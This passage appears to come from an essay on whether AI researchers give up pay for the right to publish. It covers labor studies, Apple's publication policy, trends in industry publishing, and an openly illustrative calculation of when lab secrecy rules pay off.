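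Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing job offers that different employers made to the same person. He collected the offers that postdoctoral biologists had received before choosing a position, and many had several. Employers that gave scientists more freedom offered less money, even when he left out university jobs. This result depended on comparing each person's offers. A 1999 version of the study put the difference in pay at about 25%. The freer employers also tended to let scientists pursue their own projects, so freedom to publish may not fully explain the lower pay.

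In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering about jobs that allowed publishing and higher-paid jobs that didn't. The extra pay candidates wanted in return for giving up publishing varied widely around the average. Some wouldn't give it up for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would do so for no extra pay.

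A secretive company could therefore try to hire only people who don't mind secrecy, but they may not be the people it most wants. Candidates from top institutions, and those who rated their own ability highly, asked for more money than others to give up publishing. They also cost more to hire than other candidates even when they could publish.

Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, also concluded from the answers of 1,400 junior life scientists that companies were unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. They noted that people value publishing for different reasons. Someone who accepts lower pay expecting papers to lead to a better job may later demand a raise or leave, while someone who believes in open science may stay.

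All three studies have limits as a guide to AI labs. Stern studied real job offers, but they went to biologists in the 1990s. Sauermann and Roach surveyed far more people but asked about hypothetical jobs, and people may value a principle more in a survey than when choosing a real job.

### How Apple relaxed its ban

Apple once forbade its AI researchers to publish, to keep secret anything that might go into future products. Fortune (2016) reported that the ban made it harder for the company to attract top talent and made some people doubt that it was at the forefront of AI. In November 2016 Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, said that Apple's closed approach could hinder its hiring, according to Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*. SiliconANGLE (2016) quoted a comment that if you tell researchers they can't talk about their work, "you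 basically ruin their career".

The following month Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined Apple in October, announced the change at the conference now called NeurIPS. One of his slides read, "Can we publish? Yes. Do we engage with academia? Yes," according to domain-b's *Apple to start publishing its AI research* (2016). Apple's first paper, which appeared before the end of the year, described a way to make computer-generated pictures more useful for training image recognition. It shared the best paper award at a leading computer vision conference in 2017.

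Apple's decision suggests that its managers thought secrecy was making it harder to recruit, but no public figures show whether hiring improved afterwards. LeCun was competing for the same researchers, so he had a reason to advertise Facebook's openness. The right to publish did not keep everyone at Apple. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who ran the team that built Apple's language models, was leaving for Meta, which had offered him a package worth more than $200 million.

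### What AI researchers choose now

No one appears to have surveyed AI researchers in 2025 or 2026 about how much pay they would give up for the freedom to publish. The available evidence comes from who leaves, who joins and how much they earn.

Some people still care enough about publishing to act on it, as the departures from OpenAI's economic research team suggest. According to The Information (2026), Andy Konwinski, who co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, is reacting to frontier companies publishing less by trying to persuade academics to do open research rather than work for big technology companies. His campaign doesn't show that many researchers have changed their choices.

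Other researchers have moved from one secretive company to another. Fortune (2026) reported that many of those leaving DeepMind have gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither is known for revealing more than DeepMind about how it trains its models. Anthropic also had the best retention in SignalFire's comparison, though it withholds most of its capabilities research. Its staff may value its mission, its pay or the many safety papers it does publish, so its retention doesn't prove that they don't care about publishing.

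AI researchers' pay has risen far beyond anything in the studies of biologists. Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *How sky-high AI pay warps science* (2026), a summary of an article by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier. Sanders and Schneier want institutions to stop offering such salaries, partly because they discourage academic research. If Stern's 25% discount applied to that package, the researcher would give up more than $15 million a year for the right to publish.

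Nobody knows whether the percentage holds at that level. A researcher who is already rich can afford to choose freedom over money. But Sauermann and Roach found that people who care more about money ask for less to give up publishing, and very large offers probably attract such people.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what researchers give up when they leave universities for industry. It links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records covering about two decades. Earnings for those who left permanently rose 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. Those who left also wrote 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents.

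These researchers accepted publishing much less when they took their new jobs, but not necessarily for the money. They may have wanted computing power or been tired of writing papers. The data end in 2021, when the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.9 million a year, a small fraction of the largest recent offers.

Papers still help people get into a lab. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. A secretive lab can thus choose recruits by the papers they published at universities while restricting what its own staff publish. A young researcher who later wants to leave such a lab may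 have no recent work to show the next employer.

The most sought-after researchers are in a stronger position. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reported that a small group of them was challenging executives at OpenAI and other companies. People with that much influence could bargain for the right to publish as well as for money.

Companies can meet some of this demand without revealing much. Ahmed, in *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million publications from the American AI industry. Recruiting led firms to publish more, mainly in the fields where they were hiring, but they chose to publish less commercially valuable papers. A lab's publication list may therefore be a poor guide to what a new employee could publish about its most important work.

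### Whether labs are publishing less

The share of conference papers from industry has fallen, but the fall began before most of the recent restrictions. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers empirical papers at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The proportion with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined noticeably. Later industry papers documented their methods better than earlier ones had, so outsiders could check more of what they contained.

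*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also says that industry funding of papers declined after 2020, following a long rise. It suggests that companies may have cut costs and turned to cheaper and faster ways to release results, such as preprints. Less conference publishing therefore doesn't necessarily mean more secrecy, but a company that avoids conferences may be less likely to issue formal corrections and retractions.

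Ioannidis and colleagues looked for papers from all 317 private AI companies that had reached a value of $1 billion by 2025. They counted a paper or preprint only if one of the company's researchers had played a leading role, and found 2,077. More than half of the companies had none. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of all citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers, according to 许.

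This count leaves out blog posts and most technical reports, where OpenAI and Anthropic describe much of their work, so it understates what the companies reveal. It also leaves out Google and Meta, which were already public companies. It is a better measure of how little AI startups take part in ordinary scientific publishing than of how secretive they are.

In data from Akcigit and colleagues, industry's share of AI researchers in the United States rose from 48% to 68% between about 2000 and 2019, while its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. By those figures, the average industry researcher wrote about 40% as many papers as the average academic researcher at the start of the period and about 22% as many at the end. Industry here means any employer outside higher education, so the figures are weak evidence about the frontier labs in particular.

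None of these studies measures what share of results the labs withhold. Outsiders can count published papers, but not the ones that a reviewer stopped or a researcher never bothered to write.

### When a rule stops paying for itself

A simple calculation can compare the lead a rule protects with the progress it prevents. All the figures here are invented. Suppose a lab makes one discovery a year that would shorten its lead by four months if a competitor learned of it. The chance of a competitor learning of it within the year is 40%. The lab then forbids its staff to discuss research with outsiders, and the chance falls to 25%.

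The lab expects to lose 0.40 × 4 = 1.6 months of lead a year without the rule and 0.25 × 4 = 1.0 months with it, so the rule saves 0.6 months a year.

The rule also slows the lab's own work, because its researchers hear fewer ideas and get fewer corrections. If it slows a year's progress by 5%, the lab loses 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 months, which exactly cancels the saving. With a 3% slowdown the lab would be 0.24 months better off, and with an 8% slowdown it would be 0.36 months worse off.

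The break-even slowdown depends heavily on the other figures. If the discovery were worth eight months, the rule would have a net benefit at any slowdown below 10%. If the rule cut the chance of a leak only from 40% to 35%, a slowdown of less than 2% would cancel the benefit.

| Input | Value in the illustration | Closest real measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the discovery in a year | 40% | None; the experts at RAND's workshop rated risks but didn't count leaks |
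| Chance with the rule | 25% | None; Hannah's survey measured how obliged employees felt to keep secrets |
| Value of the discovery | Four months | Estimates of how fast algorithms improve on average |
| Slowdown from lost exchange | 5% at break-even | None; existing studies count papers and disclosures, not the progress they lead to |

Only the value of the discovery is supported by much measurement. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, four months of average progress cuts it by about 29%. A lab can test whether a new method saves that much by training models with and without it. But the eight-month estimate has a range of about five to 14 months, so the saving could be anywhere between 18% and 43%.

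The calculation also assumes that the competitor doesn't change its rules. If it adopts the same rule, the first lab stops overhearing the competitor's discoveries and loses as much as it gained. Both labs then work more slowly and neither has a bigger lead. But neither would want to relax its rule alone if the slowdown was under 5%. People who want AI to progress more slowly might welcome that result, provided the labs still shared what they learned about safety.

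Secrecy's effect on safety is hard to express in months of delay. A conversation that reveals a flaw in a lab's monitoring could prevent a serious accident, even though it might not speed up the lab's research. A lab could begin to measure the slowdown by asking its researchers to note when a useful idea or correction came from someone outside the company, then comparing the numbers before and after it tightened the rules.
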